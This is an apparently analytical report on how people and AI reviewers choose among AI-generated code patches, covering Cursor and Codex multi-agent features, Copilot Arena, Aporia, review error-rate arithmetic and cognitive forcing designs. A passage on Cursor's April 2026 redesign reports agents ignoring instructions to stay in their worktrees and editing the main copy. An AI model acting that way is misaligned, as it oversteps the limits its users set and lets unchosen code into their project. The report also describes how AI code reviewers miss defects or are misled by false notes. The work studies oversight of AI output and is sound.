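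Users have some evidence besides the diffs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, Codex can run tests repeatedly as it works. Since September 2025, it has also been able to show screenshots of changes to a web page or app. OpenAI doesn't mention an order or a recommended attempt in its description of the attempts setting. It suggests that users pick the best response or, for complicated tasks, combine parts of several. A user who likes none of them doesn't have to apply any.

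At least one Codex user didn't want to compare the patches personally. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user describes asking for four versions each time and pasting all four patches, with the original request, into a chat with GPT-5, which picks the version that fits best and sometimes suggests corrections. The user wanted Codex to do this itself.

### Cursor's recommended winner

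In October 2025, the code editor Cursor began letting users run up to eight agents in parallel, according to dsebastien's *Cursor+Multi Agents*. A user could give the same prompt to several models and apply the result they preferred. Each agent worked in a Git worktree, a separate copy of the project's files, so the attempts did not overwrite one another. For a website, the user could also preview each version of the page.

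In December 2025, Cursor added a judge, a model that evaluated the agents' work once they had all finished, marked one attempt with a thumbs-up and explained its choice in a comment. Cursor said in a forum answer that the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the code to confirm that it is correct. It does not specifically favour short code, a particular style or a cheap model. Cursor did not mention running tests in that answer.

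Cursor offered this recommendation as a replacement for comparing the outputs by hand. Using it that way risks automation bias, and the announcement gave no error rate to help people decide how far to trust the judge. But one user complained that the outputs were also difficult to compare by hand, because the agents sometimes chose completely different file names and structures. Someone who would otherwise have guessed might do better with the judge.

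Cursor replaced this system in April 2026. The user now types `/best-of-n` followed by model names, and a parent agent gives the task to each model. In the talk *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill* (AI Engineer, 2026), Cursor's David Gomes ran five models on one task. The parent agent waits for all the models to finish, then compares their results, preferably in a table, and may criticise or grade them. The user can choose one result or, as Cursor (2026) announced, ask the agent to merge parts of several.

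| | Codex | Cursor, December 2025 | Cursor, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One to four | Up to eight | One for each model the user names |
| Help with comparing | Diffs, and screenshots for some tasks | Previews for websites, and the judge's comment | The parent agent's commentary |
| Recommended attempt | None described | Yes, with a thumbs-up | The parent agent may grade the attempts and help choose |
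| Combining attempts | OpenAI suggests it for complicated tasks | Not in the selection screen | The parent agent does it on request |

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, using a language model to merge attempts did worse than picking one at random. Cursor's agent may do better because it can run the merged code and correct it. But the user still has to review the result as a new solution, and having compared the separate attempts covers only part of it.

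Cursor users also know which model wrote each attempt. A model's reputation could sway them, just as the "security tool" label swayed the students in Amsterdam.

The April redesign also made it possible for code to enter the project before the user has chosen it. The old version prevented an agent from editing files outside its worktree, whereas the new commands only instruct it to stay there. Gomes acknowledged that a model can stop following this instruction in a long session and start changing the main copy. In his early tests, Anthropic's small Haiku model often did so. A user on Cursor's forum reported the same problem, with changes landing in the main branch at random. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a built-in version of worktrees in a separate window for managing agents, but the comparison command in the editor still relies on instructions.

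In Mux, a product from the development tools company Coder, an agent waits for several runs and then, in Coder's words, "synthesizes the strongest result". The user receives only that result, so the extra attempts may improve it but do not give the user a choice.

Probably only a minority of programmers use any of these features. Gomes described worktrees as a tool for advanced users, and people in the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?* questioned their value. The three companies' descriptions don't include figures on how often users pick a correct solution.

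### Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes

The research project *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has recorded a simpler kind of choice on a large scale, using a free VS Code extension that suggests code as a programmer types. Most such tools show one suggestion, but this one shows two from different language models, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing.

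Over three months, 1,642 people used the extension. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The votes show which suggestion people preferred when they found at least one worth accepting. Ignoring both suggestions does not count as a vote, so the ranking does not reflect how often people wanted neither.

Chi and colleagues expected position to influence people's choices, so they randomized the order of the two suggestions. They also waited until both were ready before showing them, so that the faster model would not have an advantage. The main text of their paper does not report how much more often people chose the top suggestion. Any preference for it could come from reading order or from the keys, since Tab is the usual way to accept a suggestion and is easier to press than Shift+Tab.

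They turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a strength *β* and estimates the probability that model *i* beats model *j* as

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

This formula has no term for position, so the correction depends on the random order. Suppose that a share *q* of votes go to the top suggestion whatever it contains, and that people prefer model A in a share *p* of the remaining votes. Model A is on top half the time, so its measured win rate is

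$$(1-q)\,p+\frac{q}{2}$$

If *p* is 70% and *q* is 40%, model A wins 62% of the votes, so it still ranks above its rival, but by a smaller margin than it should. Random order therefore preserves the ranking of models over thousands of votes, but it doesn't help a programmer who accepts the worse of two suggestions because it is on top. A developer choosing a patch for one bug can make the same mistake.

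### Why the preferred code may be wrong

The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that people considered both suggestions. Seven seconds is long enough to see which one fits the surrounding code, but rarely long enough to run either one or think through unusual inputs, so a vote mostly reflects which suggestion looked more useful.

A programmer may sensibly choose a suggestion with a small mistake if it is easy to correct. Chi and colleagues count this as an advantage of votes over tests, which would fail the suggestion. But the vote is the same whether or not the programmer noticed the mistake. The researchers propose measuring how much of the accepted code survives later editing, which would help tell the two cases apart, although a mistake that nobody notices would also survive.

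The ranking of models by votes had almost no relation to their ranking on three benchmarks that score code automatically (correlations between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 means identical order). It was closer to a ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to coding questions in a chat (0.62). These figures are imprecise because each comparison included at most ten models. The low correlations with the benchmarks also don't prove that people prefer wrong code, because the benchmark tasks differed from the ones users voted on. Votes changed considerably between types of task, and competition-style puzzles are much more common in the benchmarks than in Copilot Arena users' everyday work. Chi and colleagues warn against treating preference as the only measure of a model's quality.

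### Settling decisions before any code exists

Choosing between finished solutions can hide a decision that all of them share. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, give the example of a programmer adding access rules to a website for managing academic conferences. An agent might decide that authors cannot see who reviewed their papers, without asking whether reviewers should see who the authors are. If four attempts all made that assumption, comparing them would not raise the question.

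Their tool, Aporia, asks such questions before it writes any code. The programmer types a goal, and an agent responds with yes-or-no questions about what the program should do, five at a time. Each comes with a case for "yes", a case for "no" and links to the relevant code. The programmer can add a comment to an answer, dismiss a question or enter a decision the agent did not ask about. Aporia keeps the decisions in an editable list and turns each one into a group of tests. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, another agent writes the code and runs the tests.

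Kasibatla and colleagues tried this with 14 programmers, six of them professionals. Each had 25 minutes to add one feature to the conference website with Aporia and 25 minutes to add another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which usually writes a plan for the user to approve. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks.

Afterwards, participants described from memory what their program did. The researchers broke each description into separate rules and checked them against the program. One participant, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let those users open the paper itself. Participants' descriptions matched the code more closely when they had used Aporia.

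Nine of the 14 participants said Aporia raised points they had not thought of, and one estimated they would have missed at least five decisions without it. With Claude Code, participants relied mainly on their own knowledge to notice decisions they needed to make. Four participants found some of Aporia's questions irrelevant. Ratings of mental effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the tools, though a study this small could miss a moderate difference. Participants liked the list of decisions (4.4 out of 5) more than the tests (3.3).

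The comparison measured whether people knew what their program did, not whether they had made good decisions. Easy yes-or-no questions could also encourage people to agree without much thought. One participant came to trust the process because its questions kept matching what seemed appropriate. This trust may have been justified, but it could also make someone less likely to notice a missing question.

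### Choosing a behaviour or choosing a patch

Aporia asks the programmer to decide what the program should do, which is often the programmer's decision to make. A programmer choosing a patch must also work out what each candidate does and whether it is correct. InPaFer and TiCoder reduce that work by asking about behaviour too, but their questions can only distinguish between candidates that a tool has already generated. Aporia's questions can lead to a solution that isn't among those candidates.

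Some plausible but wrong patches come from a decision that nobody made openly. The Google agent's patch changed an app's number display in every case instead of one, and a question beforehand would probably have prevented this. Asking would have helped less with the Math41 bug, because everyone already agreed on what a variance is, and the difficulty was recognising that `length == 5` does not compute one.

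Agreeing on the behaviour doesn't guarantee that the code follows it. Aporia's tests can catch some mistakes, but the language model that writes the tests may misunderstand the decision. Programmers can discover some decisions only when they see the program running. Kasibatla and colleagues conclude that a tool should let people revise decisions later in development as well as make them early.

Comparing several written plans is a possible compromise, because differences between them can reveal a decision before any agent writes code. One person in the *Cursor 3* thread on Cursor's forum wrote that plans were often the most valuable result of several attempts, and that combining them worked well. They were complaining that `/best-of-n` did not work in the editor's planning mode, a fault Cursor acknowledged in April 2026.

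## How much safety the human decision adds

A person who reviews every patch stops some wrong ones, lets others through and turns away some correct ones. Three numbers determine how much this improves the code that goes in. Let *q* be the share of wrong patches among those the person sees, *a* the chance that the person accepts a correct patch, and *b* the chance that the person accepts a wrong one. The share of wrong patches among those accepted is then

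$$\frac{qb}{qb+(1-q)a}$$

The student experiment by Eladawy and colleagues gives rough values of 0.933 for *a* and 0.675 for *b*. If one patch in five is wrong, about the share that stronger tests found among patches from leading coding agents, the result is

$$\frac{0.20\times 0.675}{0.20\times 0.675+0.80\times 0.933}=\frac{0.135}{0.881}\approx 0.15$$

Out of 1,000 patches, the person rejects 65 of the 200 wrong ones and 54 of the 800 correct ones. About 15% of the accepted patches are therefore wrong, compared with 20% if every patch were accepted without a person deciding.

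Both rates come from one experiment with 40 students. They only approximate acceptance, because they measure what students finally submitted, and some students wrote their own patch instead of using the suggestion. Eight of the 40 who saw a wrong suggestion still submitted a correct patch, a benefit that the formula leaves out. Because the sample is small, the true value of *b* could reasonably be anywhere from 52% to 80%, which would put the share of wrong patches between 12% and 18%.

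For a given *q*, the result depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*. Someone who accepts correct and wrong patches at the same rate adds no safety, whether that rate is 90% or 10%. The Amsterdam students who judged security patches were much stricter than the students in this experiment. They judged 22% of the correct patches and 10% of the wrong ones to be correct. If they had accepted only those patches, about 10% of what they accepted would have been wrong at the same *q*, but they would have rejected 78% of the correct patches.

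### Adding an AI reviewer in front

Many teams now run an AI reviewer before a person looks at a patch. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 47% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the correct ones. The table applies those rates and the students' rates to the same 1,000 patches.

| Who checks | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are wrong |
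|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A person | 135 | 746 | 15% |
| The AI reviewer | 95 | 754 | 11% |
| Both, with independent errors | 64 | 704 | 8% |
| Both, if the person catches only what the AI reviewer also catches | 95 | 704 | 12% |

The table doesn't show that Opus reviews better than people, because the students judged small Java fixes from older tools, while Opus judged Django patches from coding agents. Some of the Django patches counted as wrong may also be acceptable.

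The 8% figure assumes that a person is as likely to catch a wrong patch the AI reviewer accepted as any other wrong patch. This is probably too optimistic, because some wrong patches are hard for any reviewer to catch. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong Django patches, and the smaller Haiku model at high effort rejected 27. Both rejected 22 of the same patches, compared with about 14 if their errors had been independent. Shen and colleagues found that differences between patches explained far more of the variation in catches than differences in model and effort setting.

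People and models can also have trouble with the same patches. Google's model judge accepted invalid patches far more often when the human raters had disagreed about them. In the last row of the table, the person accepts every wrong patch that the AI reviewer accepted but still rejects 50 correct ones, so the result is slightly worse than with the AI reviewer alone.

The overlap could also be smaller than chance would produce. If the person caught only wrong patches that the AI reviewer had missed, just 4% of the accepted patches would be wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar effect in medicine. In an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined people and AI models did best because their errors differed and cancelled out. There is some sign of a similar difference in code review. In *Human-AI Synergy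 in Agentic Code Review* (2026), more than 95% of AI agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked about testing and tried to understand the change. Projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

However, a developer who knows that a patch has passed an AI review may check it less carefully, and then the two judgments are no longer independent. The AI review may also miss more defects than the developer assumes. OpenAI let its AI code reviewer miss somewhat more defects so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

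### The price in minutes

With these rates, a person has to review about 15 patches to stop one wrong one:

$$\frac{1}{q(1-b)}=\frac{1}{0.20\times 0.325}\approx 15$$

The students spent an average of 18.1 minutes on a bug when they had a correct suggestion and 23.5 minutes when they had a wrong one. If one patch in five is wrong, the average is 19 minutes, and stopping each wrong patch takes about five hours of human time. If an AI reviewer screens the patches first, the person sees fewer wrong ones and needs about 28 reviews, or more than eight and a half hours, to stop each one, again assuming independent errors. The AI reviewer stops wrong patches at a cost of about 90 cents each.

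Five hours is probably too high an estimate for a maintainer. The students were debugging unfamiliar code, and their times include reading the code and running the tests. An equally accurate maintainer who needed five minutes per patch would spend about 77 minutes for each wrong patch stopped. But this time rises quickly as tools improve. If only one patch in 50 is wrong, a reviewer with the same error rates must check about 154 patches to stop one wrong patch.

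### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second figure was −0.27 for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when they accept or reject a patch, and 0.19 for tasks where they created something, though that gain was not reliably different from zero.

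The most important factor was whether people or the AI system were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI system alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI system recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people with the system's advice reached 69%. In a bird identification task from the same experiment, the AI system scored 73%, people scored 81%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI system.

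A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems examined, and could usually overrule the AI system in either direction. In the two-stage review above, by contrast, the person sees only the patches that the AI reviewer has passed, so a wrong patch is accepted only if both approve it. The person can still do harm by rejecting good patches.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI system alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations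 did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data. Only ten of the 74 studies had conditions where people learned whether their answers were right. When people got AI explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the estimate is uncertain. No study varied the feedback directly, so something else may explain the difference.

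The people in the patch experiments got no such feedback either, so they may have done worse than developers who learn from their mistakes. But feedback on a merged patch is usually slow and incomplete, and a developer may never hear about a wrong patch if no user complains.

### The case for a person on every patch

Many open-source projects require a person to be involved whether or not people are better at finding bugs, because someone has to answer for the code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found this requirement in 88 of 118 project policies on AI. The browser-testing project Selenium tells contributors that they "must read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output" before requesting a review. LlamaIndex, a library for building AI applications, holds human developers accountable for their changes. Astral, which makes the Python tool uv, bans autonomous agents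 because so much other software depends on its projects. These rules apply to the person who submits a patch. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also proposes giving human reviewers sole authority to merge, so that a named person has authorised each change.

A person may also know about requirements that no test checks. Many coding agents read instruction files, which tell them how to work in a particular project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of changes to these files. In 109 of 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI reviewer missed. About a quarter of people's comments pointed out something missing, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers' comments. When the researchers asked three AI agents to review changes that people had already reviewed, the best one raised 3.9% of the people's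 1,912 concerns. Instruction files are an extreme case because they have no tests. But the maintainers in METR's study who rejected so many test-passing patches were also applying standards that the tests did not cover.

A third reason to include a person is that they may prevent rare, severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including people can make sense even when an AI system is more accurate on average, provided the people prevent some of the most damaging mistakes. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 would cause a serious security breach, and that a reviewer would catch it as often as the students avoided submitting a wrong patch. Stopping one breach would then take about 3,100 reviews, or 930 hours at the students' pace. A breach could easily cost a company more than that much of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer would also stop many smaller mistakes. The catch rate is the weakest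 assumption in this estimate, because someone who has approved hundreds of good patches in a row may not look closely at the bad one.

It is also hard to verify from an approval who was responsible. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examined the documentation for Cursor, which can approve pull requests automatically. The approval record looks the same whether a person or a classifier made the judgment.

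### The case for letting low-risk patches through

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes the broadest argument against compulsory human review. He argues that reviews of AI-written code become rubber stamps because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort, while the review queue grows as agents write more code. He cites research that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that authors often wait more than a day for useful comments on their code. If reviewers were hardly checking, removing them loses little safety and saves all of that time.

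In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of the developers surveyed agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months for an internal product written entirely by the company's Codex agent. People may review a pull request but don't have to, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code, and warns against assuming that it would work elsewhere. Some of the work moved to cleaning up poor code, which took the team every Friday until it automated that as well.

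Monperrus expects AI reviewers to replace the missing human check, and this is the weakest part of his argument. Much of his evidence is that agents do well on SWE-bench, which scores patches only by whether they pass tests. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring several AI reviewers to agree before a patch is merged. In the Django experiment, requiring both Opus and Haiku to approve would still have let through 21 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 26 for Opus alone. Models from different companies might approve fewer of the same wrong patches.

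Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Meta's RADAR system, which has merged more than 331,000 changes without waiting for human review. Adams and colleagues report that these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, though RADAR had selected them because they looked safe. The system excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules. An AI coding task can use a more relaxed risk limit only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have seldom reverted or rejected them.

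### Which patches are low-risk

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and half of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* already require extra human review for high-risk changes. Sorting patches by risk could help reviewers find many more dangerous changes in the same amount of time. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A reviewer who looked only at flagged changes would find a dangerous one six times as often as one who picked changes at random.

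For bug fixes, though, it is hard to tell which patches are low-risk. The `length == 5` patch for Math41 changes only one character. RADAR's AI reviewer also counts "defensive programming additions" as a sign of safety, and a patch that hides a crash by checking for a missing value could look like such an addition. Meta trained its risk score mainly to predict production incidents. A program that returns the wrong variance without an error may never cause an incident, so the patch could get a low risk score and never show up in the incident rate.

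## Design choices at the point where the tool stops and the person chooses

How often reviewers accept a wrong patch depends partly on what the screen shows them when they choose. The table compares the main experiments and products by their design choices. The bugs, patches and participants differ between rows, so a better result in one row doesn't prove that its design was better.

| Case | Patches shown | Order | One recommended | Evidence besides the code | Label | Can refuse all | Result |
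|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT experiment (Cambronero and colleagues) | 5 | Random, same for everyone | No | Tests pass | Generated code marked | Yes, by writing a fix | About as many correct fixes as without patches |
| InPaFer (Liang and colleagues) | 8 to 48 at first | Answers shorten the list | No | Yes-or-no questions, lines run | None tested | Yes, by writing a fix | 39 of 40 repaired (plain list: 28) |
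| TiCoder, pass-or-fail version (Fakhoury and colleagues) | 5, cut to 3 or 4 | Random | No | Two tests to judge | None tested | Yes | 84% right (plain list: 40%) |
| iFix (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 5 groups | Grouped by similarity | No | Values from the failing test | None tested | Never needed | 28 of 28 right (plain list: 20) |
| Single suggestions (Eladawy and colleagues) | 1 | Not applicable | In effect | Tests pass | Source withheld | Yes, by writing a fix or stopping | 27 of 40 people shown a wrong patch submitted a plausible but wrong one |
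| Amsterdam experiment (Papotti and colleagues) | 4 or 5 | No clear effect | No | Tests pass | "Security tool", after the first choice | No | 55% of first choices wrong |
| Two model-written patches (Iannone and colleagues) | 2 | Side by side | No | Tests pass | "Human" or "model", after the first choice | No | 17% left a "model" patch, 6% a "human" one |
| Getafix | 1 | Top-ranked only | Yes | Warning gone | None tested | Yes | 42% of fixes for null warnings accepted |
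| FlowAgent | 1 | Not applicable | Yes | Tests pass | None tested | Yes | About 10% of posted fixes applied |
| Codex | 1 to 4 | None described | None described | Some screenshots | One agent made all | Yes | No published accuracy |
| Cursor, December 2025 | Up to 8 | None described | Yes, by a judge | Judge's comment, website previews | Model names | Yes | No published accuracy |

Only the InPaFer, TiCoder and iFix experiments compared interfaces on the same bugs. The others varied the patches or the labels, and each product figure describes a single design.

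### One patch or several

Showing one patch saves reading time, but it hides any good patch that the tool ranked lower. A longer list shows those patches too, but people did poorly with plain lists in both the MIT and TiCoder experiments.

*Grounded Copilot* (2022), an observational study of 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, found that some preferred to see a list of suggestions when they were exploring a problem, and some combined pieces from more than one. Another participant spent a long time trying to work out how the suggestions differed.

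An extra patch that nobody asked for also takes up attention. In Meta's trial, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, engineers said they felt obliged to check a visible AI patch before accepting the change.

None of the experiments here compared showing people one patch with showing them several from the same repair tool. The case for a short list is strongest when the candidates behave differently and the tool can show the difference.

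### Evidence that tells patches apart

InPaFer, TiCoder and iFix all gave people facts about what the candidates do. This seems to make the choice easier as well as more accurate. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, participants rated their mental workload at 28 out of 100 when they judged tests first, compared with 45 when they used the plain list. They took no longer, even with the extra step.

A designer may have to choose questions that rule out wrong patches more slowly in order to get reliable answers. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, questions about the values of variables removed wrong patches fastest at first. But developers seldom used these questions because they were hard to answer, and more often chose questions about which method to change.

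A tool can automatically find inputs that help a developer choose between patches. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that runs every candidate on the same generated inputs, groups the candidates that behave alike, and then picks a solution itself. A tool could also use the method's records to show a developer an input for which two patches give different outputs. If only one output is right for that input, at least one of the patches must be wrong.

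### Explanations and the cost of checking

Many tools explain a suggestion in words instead of showing what it does. Earlier research had mostly found that explanations do not stop people from following wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that checking many of those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people.

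Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced these errors. Solving a maze that size alone takes a lot of work, but following a coloured line is still fairly easy. Later studies found that explanations helped more when they were easier to follow, and that people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

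A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. If a patch has a chance *p* of being wrong, a wrong patch costs *L*, and checking costs *c*, then checking is worthwhile when

$$c<pL$$

Suppose checking a patch takes five minutes and always finds any mistake. If one patch in five is wrong, checking saves time on average when a wrong patch would waste more than 25 minutes. If only one in 50 is wrong, a wrong patch would have to waste more than about four hours. So as tools improve, reviewers have less reason to check unless checking also gets faster.

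The maze result may not apply to a model's written account of a patch. It is easy to see that a path goes through a wall, but a fluent explanation of a bug can take as long to verify as the code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, found that comments in AI-generated JavaScript affected how much of it programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. So comments can influence people without making the code easier to test.

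The closest test on code supports making checks easier. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) studied an editor that displays a program's values as it runs, so programmers don't have to add print statements to see them. Programmers who used it judged AI-generated code more accurately, and fewer of them trusted the code too much or too little. The editor helped only on tasks where running the code was a good way to check it.

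*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gave eight developers a live map of a project's parts while a coding agent changed it, and gave eight others only a chat window. Both groups finished every task and scored about the same on understanding the project, but those with the map reported more mental demand and less trust in the agent. The experiment didn't test whether developers would catch a wrong patch.

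The evidence shown with a patch can also be false. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), AI reviewers checked C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities using notes from an analysis program. When a note falsely said that a safety check was present, the reviewers' detection rate for real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Verifying each note separately raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, but the gain for a second model was not significant. The experiment tested models, not people, but it is a reason to verify an assurance before showing it beside a patch.

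### Cognitive forcing

Even an easy check helps only if people do it. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they see or accept a recommendation. The main experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), had 199 online participants.

Participants saw pictures of meals. They had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers compared six interfaces:

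- no AI
- a suggestion with an explanation
- the same, with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure
- a suggestion that appeared only on request
- a suggestion that appeared after the person had made a first choice
- a suggestion that appeared after a 30-second wait

The last three are forms of cognitive forcing. The table gives the pooled results for identifying the ingredient to replace.

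| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. For the complete answer, which also required the best replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, but this difference was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

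Forcing also brought no significant overall gain. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that correct answers fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. In patch review, this would mean that people accept fewer wrong patches but reject more good ones. That trade makes sense when accepting a wrong patch does much more harm than missing a good one.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly on the complete answer when the AI was wrong, and they also liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones. A company that judges an interface by user satisfaction could therefore remove the step that was preventing mistakes.

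Recent tests come closer to programming, but none measures whether people accept wrong patches. *Do Not Copy/Paste* (2026) describes a small pilot that made AI-generated code harder to copy directly. Participants with this barrier reported more editing and better understanding, and their frustration stayed low. They also needed more attempts to submit a solution. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) developed seven kinds of friction for novices, mainly to help them learn.

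*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. A step focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental load, but participants thought a "what if" step was more helpful. TiCoder may also have worked partly through cognitive forcing, since people judged its tests before they saw any code, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the tests themselves.

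*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that programmers who write a change themselves soon find out whether they understand the code, because they fail if they don't. Someone who reviews a passing AI patch gets no such signal. Requiring the reviewer to answer a question about how the program should behave could provide one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends asking for a specific check instead of "Have you reviewed this?", and adding friction mainly where people accept suggestions quickly. Both arguments still need testing on patches.

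Only 25% of the 116 people surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Those who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53), but they may also be better programmers, so forcing everyone to read more might not have the same effect.

### Scores, order and refusing every patch

Designers of a tool that ranks patches have to decide whether to show the scores. Hiding them stops people from giving a number too much weight, but it also hides when patches score about the same. In the system of Bahrami and colleagues, at least two different patches tied for first place in most cases, and a developer shown only one of them would not know about the tie.

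A hidden score can also measure the wrong thing, such as whether a developer will accept a patch instead of whether it is correct. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 66,329 interactions at a technology company to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. Past acceptance was one of the predictors. Hiding low-scoring suggestions would reduce interruptions. But a persuasive wrong patch could still score well, and the developers who accept most readily would probably see the most suggestions.

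The evidence for showing scores is weak so far. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence percentage to an explanation did no better than the explanation alone. Chou and colleagues cite a code-completion experiment in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped, but highlighting the code to which the model had given a low probability did not. A score that shows reviewers where to look may be more useful than one that rates the whole patch.

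Ranking saves time when it puts good patches first, but people may treat the top position as a recommendation. *Grounded Copilot* reports that the first suggestion programmers saw influenced how they judged the others. A new random order for each person keeps any one patch from consistently benefiting from its position, but discards whatever the ranking got right. The MIT researchers used one random order for everyone, so their results can't separate the effect of a patch's position from the effect of its content. No experiment in this report compared ranked patches with randomly ordered ones. A reasonable compromise is to rank patches when their scores clearly differ and shuffle those that tie.

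A "none of these" button is easier to justify, since many of the Amsterdam students had to adopt a patch they had not called correct. The tool's developers could also see when people had rejected the whole list, though some of those lists would contain a good patch. The button isn't enough by itself, because Fakhoury and colleagues offered that option with the plain list too, and only 40% of answers were right. None of these studies compared the same list with and without the button.

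### When to reveal who made a patch

A label showing where a patch came from can help people decide how closely to check it, but they may also rely on the label instead of checking. If reviewers see the label first, they may look harder at the patch, as developers did in the eye-tracking experiment by Tang and colleagues. If they see it after making a first judgment, it can still change their final choice, as it did in both patch experiments.

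These experiments do not show when a tool should reveal a patch's source, because none compared early and late labels on the same patches. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes hiding the source in experiments on AI reviewers, since a model may favour code that resembles its own. When a person is choosing, the tool could record the choice first and then show the label without inviting them to switch. Anyone who wanted to switch would have to give a reason based on the code. Projects that require disclosure would still get it before merging.

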